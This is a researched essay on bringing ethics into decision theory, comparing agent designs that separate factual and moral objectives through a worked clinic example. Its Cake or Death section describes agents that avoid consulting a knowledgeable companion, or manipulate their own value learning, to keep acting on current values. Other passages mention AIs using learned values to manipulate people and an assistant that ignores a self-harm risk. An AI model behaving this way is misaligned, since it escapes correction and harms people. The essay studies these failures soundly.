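# Agents with separate factual and moral objectives: bringing ethics into decision theory

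## Decision theory and the places where ethics can enter it

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will bring about. In the standard version, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a single number, called a utility, to each possible result. It then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Nothing in this scheme is specifically moral. Designers who want a program to avoid harming people or breaking promises usually assign lower utilities to results that involve either.

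An artificial agent can instead keep its beliefs about the world and its beliefs about right and wrong in separate variables. Factual variables represent how the world is, such as whether a patient is ill, and moral variables represent what is right or good, such as which of two ethical theories is correct. Such an agent has a factual objective (accurate beliefs about the world), a task objective (the non-moral job its designers built it for) and a moral objective (acting rightly), and it has to combine them whenever it acts. Whether this improves on a single utility function that includes ethics depends a good deal on how standard decision theory works.

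### Acts, states and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory Steele and Stefánsson set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An act is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control, about which it may be unsure. An outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state. Savage gave belief and desire different objects: the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. With a credence P(s) in each state and a utility u for each outcome, the expected utility of an act a is

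EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(outcome of a in s), summed over all states s,

and a rational agent, on this theory, prefers the act with the highest total.

Frank Jackson's 1991 example is the usual illustration. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), give the perfect cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and John's death −100. B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected utility of 90, so Jill should prescribe A.

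In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a number like 90 from a person's choices between gambles. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for a perfect cure, someone who places partial relief at 90 is indifferent between partial relief for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of the perfect cure and a 5% chance of death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences over gambles meet four conditions (among them that the preferences never run in a circle), then those preferences rank gambles by the average value of some utility function. The zero point and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so the theory gives no basis for comparing one person's 90 with another's. This limitation is more serious when the numbers come from rival moral views.

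Jackson's case also shows the difference between two senses of "ought". In the objective sense, which depends on the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. In the subjective sense, which depends on her beliefs, she ought to prescribe A, the one drug she knows is not the best. Tarsney and colleagues add a "prospective" sense, which depends on her evidence and differs from the subjective one if her beliefs do not match that evidence. They also point out that we would blame Jill for gambling on B even if B turned out to be the cure. The case is a counterexample to the rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, because B has an even chance of being objectively right and A has none.

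### Choices in sequence

Savage's scheme covers one choice. Computer scientists who design agents mostly use a model for a run of choices, the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto present in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then returns a new state s′ and a reward r, which is always a single number. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each new state and reward, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, with no further help from the past. A policy is a rule that fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

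G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot, for example, earns 1 for every can it collects and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Those rewards, together with the probabilities of finding cans and of running flat, settle whether it should search or recharge when the battery is low. With only one step to take, expected return is expected utility under another name.

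"State" has a wider meaning here than in Savage's theory, since the agent's own actions can change it. If the agent cannot observe the state directly, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent assigns probabilities to the states it might be in.

Sutton and Barto make two assumptions that bear on ethics. The first is the "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The second is that the reward is computed outside the agent, in its environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. The agent may have to learn by trial which actions bring reward, but the basic model cannot represent doubt about whether the reward is the right thing to pursue.

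### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing what matters

Jill is uncertain only about facts. She does not know what drug B will do, but she has no doubt that killing John would be worse than leaving him with a rash. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes someone who is uncertain about morality instead. Alice has £20, enough for a pleasant meal out or for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knew every relevant fact about what the money would do, she might not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Similarly, a government could know exactly what a carbon tax would cost people now and what harm it would spare people later, and still not know how to weigh the two groups.

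"Will this harm anyone?" is a factual question, and "Does this harm matter more than a promise?" is a moral one. People mix the two in ordinary speech. Someone unsure about boiling lobsters may doubt that lobsters feel pain or that their pain matters much. A biologist could settle only the first doubt because, as Hume pointed out, no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

MacAskill and colleagues model moral uncertainty in the same way as factual uncertainty. The agent has a credence in each of several moral views, where a moral view is any theory or principle that ranks or scores actions morally. The score a view gives an option is the option's choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that view. In their model, the credences need not be precise, and some views may rank options without scoring them. Philosophers dispute whether moral confidence is a credence,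 but assuming that it is makes it possible to describe a case numerically.

### The clinic and the bus driver

A clinic runs a software agent that handles its messages and records. The agent learns, in confidence, that a bus driver may have a condition that causes blackouts, and its credence that the driver is ill is 0.2. It can stay silent, ask the driver's permission to consult a doctor, or notify the driver's employer. Its task objective is to keep the clinic's work moving, and on that objective the three options score 10, 6 and 4.

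The agent has a credence of 0.6 in a welfare view, which scores options by how people fare, and 0.4 in a confidentiality view, which scores them by how well they keep the driver's trust. Under the welfare view, silence scores −100 if the driver is ill and 0 if not, asking scores −8, and notifying scores −5. Under the confidentiality view, silence scores 0, asking −4, and notifying −20.

| Option | Task value | Welfare view, driver ill (probability 0.2) | Welfare view, driver well (probability 0.8) | Welfare view, average | Confidentiality view |
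|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | −100 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Ask the driver's leave | 6 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Notify the employer | 4 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −20 |
| *Agent's credence in the view* | | | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average for silence is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20. For simplicity, the case keeps the welfare scores for asking and notifying the same whether or not the driver is ill. In practice they would differ, because a healthy driver might lose a job over a needless report and an ill one might refuse to see a doctor. The case also places both views on one scale by stipulation, though real moral views do not come with a common scale.

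An ordinary agent has a single utility function, which in this case contains only the task values. Silence gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, asking gives 6 and notifying gives 4, so the agent stays silent. Silence is worth 10 whether or not the driver is ill, and the agent would still choose it if the probability of illness were 0.9 instead of 0.2. The agent also has no reason to find out more about the driver, because new information is valuable to an expected-utility maximiser only if it might change the choice. By the standards of decision theory, the agent has made no mistake. Steele and Stefánsson describe the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires an agent ought to have.

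The moral columns differ from the task column and from each other. On the welfare view alone, notifying is best, at −5. Silence scores −100 times the probability of illness, so it would be better than notifying if that probability fell below 0.05. A scan that lowered it to 0.02 would make silence the best option, at −2. The same scan would not change the confidentiality column or the credences of 0.6 and 0.4. In the objective sense of "ought", the welfare view requires notifying if the driver is ill and silence if the driver is well. In the subjective sense, it requires notifying.

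Neither moral view ranks asking first, whatever the driver's health. Jackson's drug A was also certain not to be the best option, yet it was the right one to prescribe. The doubt in that case was about facts, and whether the same reasoning applies to doubt between moral views depends on the rules for combining those views.

### Inside the utility function

How could the clinic's designers get ethics into the agent? The most familiar way is to put it in the utilities. *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty*, a forum post, gives a general formula for this: choose the act a that maximises

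Σ P(w | a) × f(w, a), summed over all resulting states of the world w,

where f is a "social welfare function" that may depend on the state of the world, on the act, or on both. Deontology, the ethics of duties and prohibitions, comes out as the special case in which f depends on the act alone. The bus-driver case fits the pattern. The confidentiality scores depend only on the option, while the welfare score for silence depends on the driver's health as well. The post leaves open whether the formula covers an agent that pursues social welfare and its own utility at the same time, which is precisely the clinic agent's position.

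Utility functions can represent more of ethics than people often suppose. If it matters morally that an act is a lie, a modeller can add "and the agent lied" to the description of every outcome of that act and lower the utility accordingly. Much of non-consequentialist ethics, which holds that more than results matters, fits the standard formula when outcomes are redescribed this way. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), conclude that decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the main non-consequentialist theories but that other versions are hard to accommodate, so decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist but not quite neutral between ethical theories. They also doubt that a model captures the motives behind such a theory just by giving the right answers.

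Suppose the designers attach a penalty K to the outcome "silent, and the driver is ill". Silence now has an expected utility of 10 − 0.2K, which falls below the 6 for asking once K exceeds 20. A penalty of 100 therefore makes the agent ask. But if the clinic gets busier and the task value of silence rises to 30, the expected utility of silence becomes 30 − 20 = 10, and the agent keeps quiet again even though no one has changed a moral judgment. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) raises the same worry about a robot that can resuscitate a patient or recharge its battery. It is easy to construct a case in which charging has the higher expected utility, although the robot should plainly save the patient.

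One can always raise the penalty K, but the harder problem is that its value does not show why it was included. Steele and Stefánsson observe that expected utility theory cannot describe the reasons for an agent's preferences. The agent would act identically whether a K of 100 stood for passengers' lives or for the cost of a lawsuit.

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train agents by reward, often start by giving ethics its own reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found many systems that add an ethical reward to the usual rewards for profit or efficiency. Some then combine the rewards back into one number. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method that looks for a weight on the moral reward large enough to guarantee that every policy which is best overall is also morally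 best. The method still uses a weighted sum, but the guarantee resolves the charging-robot worry in the environment for which the designers computed the weight.

### As a constraint on acts

Designers can instead leave the utilities unchanged and forbid some of the options. The rule "Never share confidential information without permission" rules out notifying, and the clinic agent then chooses silence. "Never leave the public exposed to a serious risk" rules out silence, and the agent chooses to ask. If both rules apply, asking is the only option left. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* also found this pattern in systems that penalise bad behaviour but don't reward good behaviour. Some of these also require the agent to behave ethically even during training.

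Constraints are hard to apply to risk. A rule against any risk to the public would forbid nearly everything, including running buses. A rule could instead forbid only risks above a threshold, but it is hard to justify choosing 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Tarsney and colleagues report a deeper problem, due to Jackson and Michael Smith, which also arises in the clinic. Suppose the rule forbids silence whenever the chance that it leaves an ill driver on the road is above 0.25. If two unrelated drivers each have a 0.2 chance of being ill, the rule allows the agent to stay silent about both when it considers them one at a time. But the chance that at least one of them is ill is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the rule forbids the same silence if a single decision covers both drivers. It is hard to believe that whether silence is permissible depends on how many decisions the agent makes.

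Giving the constraint strict priority over everything else avoids the threshold, but it would have the agent sacrifice any amount of good to reduce the probability of a violation even slightly. A more promising repair, which Tarsney and colleagues credit to Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach and to D. Black, caps the value of good results. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts −1000, then no number of lives justifies a certain killing, yet a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake. The drawbacks are that, past a certain point, saving more lives adds almost no value, and that the constraint is once again part of the utility function.

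### As something the agent has beliefs about

The remaining possibility is for the agent to hold beliefs about the moral question itself. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) represent each ethical theory t as a function that gives every available action a real number, its choiceworthiness. A credence function c gives each theory a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to 1. The clinic example has two theories, welfare with c = 0.6 and confidentiality with c = 0.4, and the table above gives their choiceworthiness values. Szabo and Modgil mostly interpret a credence as the share of a population that favours the theory, but it can also represent one individual's confidence.

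*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the idea to Markov decision processes. Each theory has its own choiceworthiness function over states and actions, which fills the role of the usual reward function, and the agent must find a compromise among the theories based on its credence in each. The credences come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The paper treats an agent that revises its credences from experience as an ambitious direction for future research.

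Treating "the welfare view is correct" as one more state of the world fits awkwardly into Savage's scheme. Savage requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state, but a crash that follows silence would be terrible if the welfare view is correct and would not count against silence if the confidentiality view is. A modeller can write the moral truth into the outcome, as in "a crash, where welfare is what counts". But Savage's theory also requires preferences over every pairing of states with outcomes, including acts that produce this outcome in states where welfare is not what counts, and such acts make no sense. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of the theory has no such requirement. In it the agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions, so moral propositions can in principle be included with the rest.

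Even then, the link between believing something good and wanting it is contentious. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that if an agent's desire for a proposition is necessarily tied to its belief that the proposition is good, expected utility theory makes the agent incoherent as its beliefs change. Steele and Stefánsson report that some philosophers have formulated the tie in ways that avoid Lewis's argument, while others, including Stefánsson, hold that his proof rests on a false assumption. The argument would apply only to agents whose desires are nothing more than beliefs about what is good. The clinic agent also has a task objective, and its designers could build in a disposition to act on its moral credences.

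*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a 2016 design in which the agent has beliefs about ethics. The agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process where the ethical principle is a utility function hidden in the environment, and it has to learn what that function is. The agent can therefore be unsure about ethics and improve with evidence, but it does so by treating what is right as another hidden fact about its surroundings.

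## Agents with separate factual and moral variables

A designer can give an agent moral beliefs distinct from its factual ones by treating what is right as a hidden fact. Others have kept a moral score separate from the task score, trained the moral part of the agent on separate data, or written that part as a separate program. An agent can have one of these kinds of separation without the others.

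The idea has no single founding text, and different fields use different terms for it. Computer scientists who model agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions have long added norms to their models. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several of these systems. One, by Kollingbaum and Norman, has a language for writing down beliefs, goals, plans and norms. In another, EMIL-A, agents recognise new norms and form "normative beliefs" about them. Writers on moral philosophy instead use the terms empirical and moral uncertainty, as in the forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*.

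### What "separate" can mean

The clinic agent has one variable for whether the driver is ill and another for which of the two moral views is correct. If these variables are independent, the chance that the driver is ill and the welfare view is correct is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. But separate variables can be dependent. If the agent thought the welfare view more likely to be correct when most patients endorse it, a survey of patients would change its moral credence too.

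*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) has a good example of purely factual variables in a moral problem. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Each time he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying. If he steals, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. His next delivery is two steps away, so he has a 0.16 chance of living if he waits for it. If he steals at once, he has a 0.75 chance of living and Carla has a 0.25 chance of dying. People can agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about whether Hal may steal.

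Separate objectives are separate scores for the same act. The clinic agent scores silence at 10 for the task and −20 on the welfare view. It would still have two objectives if it were certain of the welfare view and so had no uncertain moral variable. Many designs have separate objectives. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, describes systems that complete a task while following an ethical framework. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares an "amoral" rescue agent, which only carries out the rescue the user assigned, with a "deontic" one that also obeys rules such as a ban on entering hazardous areas. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* has one objective for each moral theory and a credence in each.

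Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a philosophical reason for separate objectives. Calling an act right or wrong presupposes a standard, and an act can be right by the standard of self-interest but wrong by that of morality. An agent that learns from rewards therefore needs a distinct moral reward function before anyone can meaningfully call its behaviour moral. If designers mix points for the task with penalties for wrongdoing, the policy that scores best on the mixture may be best for neither the task nor morality.

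When an agent has separate learning signals, different experiences correct its factual and moral parts. The clinic agent might learn about illness from test results and about confidentiality from an ethics committee's rulings. If it learned from a single reward, it would receive the same low number for misjudging the driver's health as for misjudging what the driver is owed.

Separate modules are pieces of software that have their own memory and pass messages to each other. Their practical benefit is that an operator can replace the moral module without retraining the rest. But they guarantee little about the other kinds of separation. Two modules could share one objective, and a single neural network could represent illness and moral views as distinct quantities without an identifiable boundary between them.

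### Accurate beliefs and the agent's job

The factual objective differs from the task objective, though the two are easy to confuse because an agent usually needs accurate beliefs to do its job. In the clinic, a scan is worthless on the task objective alone but useful on the factual objective. A standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. With its credence of 0.2, the agent scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the driver is ill and 0.2² = 0.04 if not, so its expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding the credence down to 0 would raise the expected score to 0.2. An agent with only a factual objective therefore has no reason to distort its belief, and it has a good reason to order a scan, since a conclusive one would bring the score to 0.

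A task objective can also distort what an agent learns. In the forum post *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that learns the concept of a chocolate bar through ordinary dealings with people and gains only from getting the concept right. If its job were instead to make chocolate bars, and it had to learn the definition as it went, it would do better at the job with a looser definition. It might end up counting any lump of matter as a chocolate bar, while keeping a second, accurate concept for other purposes.

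One commenter replied that Armstrong had rigged the example by separating the AI's goal from the rest of its knowledge, and that nobody has a reason to build an AI that way. Armstrong answered that connecting the two is not enough, because something must also make the terms in the goal come to mean what people meant by them. Present-day language models have an accurate concept of a chocolate bar, but their training could still reward a different one. If the clinic agent had to learn what counts as "a serious risk to the public", and only task rewards shaped the definition, it would tend to learn a definition that allowed it to stay silent.

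On the moral side, acting rightly is similarly distinct from having accurate beliefs about what is right. An agent could be an excellent moral theorist but have no disposition to act on its conclusions. In most of the designs below, moral learning is a means to acting rightly.

### Cake or Death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted an alternative to programs that must be given their moral rules in advance. MedEthEx, for example, learned from sample dilemmas how to rank medical duties, but its designers had to supply the duties. Abel and colleagues' agent instead considers several possible utility functions, exactly one of which is the "true" ethical one. It stores a probability for each complete state of the world, which includes both the ordinary facts and which utility function is true. Each observation updates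 these probabilities in the usual way. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected total of true ethical utility.

The main illustration, Cake or Death, is named after an Eddie Izzard comedy routine. The agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical. Either act is worth 0 otherwise. The agent can also ask a companion who knows the answer and gives it truthfully, and asking does not reduce its utility.

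- Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Killing at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking, and then doing whichever is ethical, has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

So the agent asks. But an agent with almost the same parts can refuse to ask, as Armstrong had shown in an earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*. Suppose the agent judges its future acts by its present mixture of values, half for cake and half for death. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If the agent asks, it is equally likely to do either, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill, for 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning.

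One repair is to value a cake at its full 1 in any world where the answer turns out to be "cake". Asking is then worth 2 again. But a subtler failure remains. Suppose the agent works out that its companion would say "cake", yet changes its moral credences only when it actually hears the answer. Asking will now lead to a cake, worth 1, while keeping quiet leaves it free to kill for an expected 1.5. To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no act should change the agent's moral credences in a direction that the agent can predict. For every act a and every candidate utility function u,

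expected value of P(u is correct), given a = P(u is correct) now.

Abel and colleagues' agent meets this condition because the true utility function is a fixed part of the hidden state. If the agent can predict that its companion will say "cake", it already has evidence that baking is ethical and should already have updated its credence. The agent that fails the condition uses one model to predict what people will say and another to judge what is right, with no proper link between them. So factual and moral variables can be distinct, but in this design they need to belong to one joint model.

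The same method can measure how much the clinic agent would gain by resolving each of its doubts. Suppose the agent ignores the task and averages the moral scores over both variables, as Abel and colleagues' agent would. With its current information, its best option is to ask the driver's permission, which scores 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−4) = −6.4. If an infallible ethics committee told it which view was correct, it would notify the employer under the welfare view, at −5, and stay silent under the confidentiality view, at 0, for an average of −3. If it had an infallible medical test instead, it would stay silent about a healthy driver, which scores 0 on either view, and ask permission if the driver were ill, for an average of 0.2 × (−6.4) = −1.28. The test raises the expected score by 5.12 and the committee raises it by 3.4, so an agent that could have only one of them should choose the test.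 An agent with a fixed set of moral scores could also calculate the value of the test, but it could not represent the information the committee would provide.

Whether an agent should ask about its owner's preferences depends partly on the penalty for asking, as Abel and colleagues' second example shows. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it does not know whether its owner values the object more than the robot. Asking reduces its reward by 0.5. A long, safe route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. A short route through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. The paper concludes that in a fire the robot should ask first, but by these figures asking beats the long route only if the robot's credence that the owner prefers the object is above 0.625. At even odds, asking is worth 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5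 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the long route.

Abel and colleagues consider this sensitivity to downsides a safety feature, because their agent would not carry out horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. But this is reassuring only if the agent starts out thinking it likely enough that the experiments are wrong.

Knoks and Slavkovik object to the model's ethics. In one of its states, the single true ethical utility function gives killing three people a reward of 3, which makes killing them morally right. They describe a parallel case in which an agent is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, and "sensibly" asks before doing either. They allow that Abel and colleagues may have meant the state as a possibility the agent cannot yet rule out, or as a joke.

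Treating the world where killing is ethical as one the agent cannot yet exclude answers part of the objection. A student can be unsure whether 391 is prime even though it is not prime in any possible world, and an agent could likewise be unsure about a moral claim that could not have been true. The rest of the objection is that the agent acts on this possibility. If it had no one to ask, it would kill whenever its credence p that killing is ethical exceeded 0.25, the point above which 3p is greater than 1 − p. An agent 70% sure that killing is wrong would still kill. This is largely the fault of the scores, because killing scores 0 in the state where it is wrong. A score of −1000 there would raise the threshold to about 0.997.

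Knoks and Slavkovik also object that acting ethically is this agent's only goal. It has a moral variable but no task, so we can't use the model to decide what the clinic agent should do when its job and its morals conflict.

### An uncertain utility function

*Moral uncertainty*, an article on the website Arbital, generalises the idea. The agent has a "meta-utility function", which assigns an ordinary utility function to each possible world. In the article's deliberately arbitrary example, the utility of eating cake is 8 if Oswald killed Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy killed Oswald. The agent stores probabilities for the worlds, updates them on evidence of any kind, and chooses the act with the highest average utility. According to the article, the agent in this example will want to study political history.

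The agent will want to research the history only if what it learns could change its choice. Suppose it can also have a pie, worth 9 in every world, and thinks the two histories equally likely. Cake and pie then both have an expected value of 9. If the agent knew the true history, it could eat cake where cake is worth 10 and pie otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so the research is worth 0.5.

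The article also says that moral uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation "in order to function as ...". For example, the right utility function might be U₁ if a coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails, but somebody flipped the coin inside a sealed box and then blew it up. An agent that can never learn the result will behave exactly as if it were certain that its utility function was 0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂.

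This is a serious matter for the clinic agent. If nothing it could observe would ever shift its credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would act just like an agent whose one moral scale put silence at −60 if the driver is ill and 0 if not, asking at −6.4 and notifying at −11. The clinic's staff could still read the moral variable and correct it by hand, which is a real advantage over a single set of blended scores. But the agent itself would never have a reason to consult the ethics committee. (The argument assumes that the agent averages its utility functions. If it took a vote among moral views instead, no single utility function need reproduce its choices.)

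The Arbital agent is certain of its meta-utility function, so it is uncertain only about which world it is in. A designer who wants it to learn ethics has to decide which observable facts bear on which moral view. Cake or Death avoids that problem by including a companion who knows the answer, but people disagree about whether anyone can learn a moral truth from observation.

### Free agents

In forum posts that began in December 2023, Michele Campolo proposes an agent that revises its values by reasoning. Campolo calls it a "free agent", meaning that it is free to think for itself. It need not be free to act, so even a chatbot that could answer only yes or no might qualify.

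The agent stores a world model and an evaluation. The world model is a network of states connected by the actions that lead from one to another, and the agent extends it through experience. The evaluation assigns a number to each state, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent can also perform "mental actions" in a private workspace, where it copies in information, alters it and compares it with what it remembers. It learns to combine these actions into sequences because reasoning helps it reach the states it already values. The designer chooses only the initial numbers in the evaluation, and the agent occasionally changes them by applying the same reasoning to the evaluation.

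In the clinic, a free agent might begin with the task values of 10, 6 and 4, then lower the value of silence after reading about road accidents and medical ethics. The basic model has no way to represent a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view. One commenter regarded this as a serious gap and suggested that the agent should weigh many rival hypotheses about both facts and values. Campolo replied that the model was only indicative. Another commenter asked how a free agent differs from an ordinary utility maximiser whose changes are hard to predict. Campolo accepted that one could in theory describe the whole process as optimising one fixed utility function, but thought it more useful to describe the values as changing.

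The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Campolo pays too little attention to the initial evaluation, which Byrnes considers central. He argued that any two people have a lot in common that an AI might not share, so agreement among people is weak evidence that AIs would come to agree with them. He also mentioned stories of sociopaths who, when people tried to teach them to care about others, came to understand other people's values better and used that knowledge to manipulate them. Campolo expects agents with different starting points to converge somewhat, but does not know how much and would leave that question to experiment.

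Campolo defends convergence more directly in later posts. In one from August 2025, Campolo argues that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. The post describes two cases. In the first, pressing a button would spare you great suffering in the future. In the second, it would spare a stranger instead, and you would feel neither empathy nor guilt. Campolo thinks a rational agent would press the button in both cases, because in each it would be reasoning about suffering that it does not feel at the time. Campolo concedes that this proves nothing about agents in general. The thought experiment relies on people predicting what they would do without certain human feelings, which they may not do well.

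In a post from April 2026, Campolo replaces the single evaluation with several "forces", such as habits, emotions and the agent's reasoned sense of what is worth doing. Each force gives every available act a strength, and the agent takes the act with the largest total. Suppose habit gives the clinic agent's options of silence, asking and notifying strengths of 10, 6 and 4, and reasoning gives them 0, 5 and 1. The totals are 10, 11 and 5, so the agent asks. Campolo argues that an agent able to reason about itself will come to prefer being moved by reliable reasoning, and will then act morally. But Campolo assumes that such agents would agree, after enough learning and thought, that reducing suffering is among the things most worth doing. An agent with a very different starting evaluation might reason just as carefully in pursuit of something else.

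### GRACE and the "flattening" problem

The designs so far put moral and factual variables in one decision-maker, but *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision-maker. In most current agents, a single policy turns the agent's internal state into an act. Jahn and colleagues call this "flattening", because one function combines pursuing the goal, morally limiting that pursuit and reconciling the two. They connect it to a view in philosophy that there are several kinds of "ought", such as moral, legal and prudential ones, which no single procedure can straightforwardly unify.

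They trace four practical problems to flattening. Nobody can see the grounds for a decision, especially if the policy is a neural network. Implicit moral limits tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. A person who objects to a decision has no particular rule to challenge. Finally, checking the agent's ethics requires checking the whole policy.

GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) has a moral module that determines which types of action the agent may take, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk". A decision-making module, which can be almost any existing agent, then picks the specific act that best serves the task. A guard blocks any act that isn't of a permitted type.

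The moral module stores facts that count as reasons, rules that lead from those facts to types of action, and a ranking of the rules for cases where they conflict. The ranking may be incomplete. A "moral advisor", who could be a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the module by stating which act was wrong, what the agent should have done, and why. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes.

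A patient writes to the assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the privacy rule applies, and the message contains no explicit wish. The assistant may only protect the location, so it cannot send help and does nothing. The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule, because the privacy rule had caused the mistake.

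Next, a patient sends the same message but adds a plea not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting the risk outranks privacy, but there is no ranking between reporting and following the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits both reporting and staying out. The decision-making module then chooses between them, and it may consider the real risk of self-harm, the chance that an intervention would succeed and the effect on its own task. In the example it decides to call for help, since that also fits its goal of providing good therapy. But this leaves the hardest moral question in the case to a module that was supposed to deal only with the task. If the assistant's task were to keep patients subscribed, it might stay out instead, and GRACE would permit that too.

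The separation of moral from factual judgment is also incomplete. The new rule applies only if harm is "sufficiently foreseeable", so the moral module must estimate the chance of harm and decide whether it is high enough. Suppose the clinic agent used the privacy rule and the reporting rule. If a 0.2 chance of illness counted as foreseeable harm, reporting would be the only permitted type of action and the agent would notify the employer. If it did not count, the agent would have to protect the driver's information. It could do that by staying silent or by asking permission, and it would stay silent because silence has a task value of 10, against 6 for asking. In neither case would the agent ask permission unless somebody added a rule favouring it.

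GRACE only partly solves the problems of flattening. It helps anyone who wants to challenge or test a moral rule, since there is now a rule to examine. It helps less with opacity and unfamiliar situations, because some component still has to recognise private information or foreseeable harm in a patient's message. That component will probably be a neural network, with the faults that Jahn and colleagues attribute to neural networks. They have built two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but have yet to measure how reliably the full system follows its moral rules or how much task performance it loses.

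| Design | Separate variables | Separate objectives | Separate learning signals | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ethical utility function (Abel and colleagues) | Yes, within one joint model | No, the agent has no task besides acting ethically | No, the same updating covers facts and ethics | No |
| Uncertain utility function (Arbital) | Yes, but every moral doubt reduces to a doubt about which world is actual | No, there is one meta-utility function | No | No |
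| Free agents (Campolo) | Yes, a world model and an evaluation | No, one evaluation covers everything the agent values | Partly: experience extends the world model, and reasoning revises both | No |
| GRACE (Jahn and colleagues) | Partly: the moral rules are separate, but the moral module also makes factual judgments | Yes, moral permission and task value | Yes, the moral advisor corrects the rules | Yes |

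## The gap between is and ought inside an agent

Abel and colleagues' agent learns what is ethical from a companion who already knows, and GRACE learns it from a moral advisor. An agent might instead try to work it out from ordinary observations, the way it works out whether a driver is ill. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that this is possible. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs and then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume thought they should explain how it could follow from what came before.

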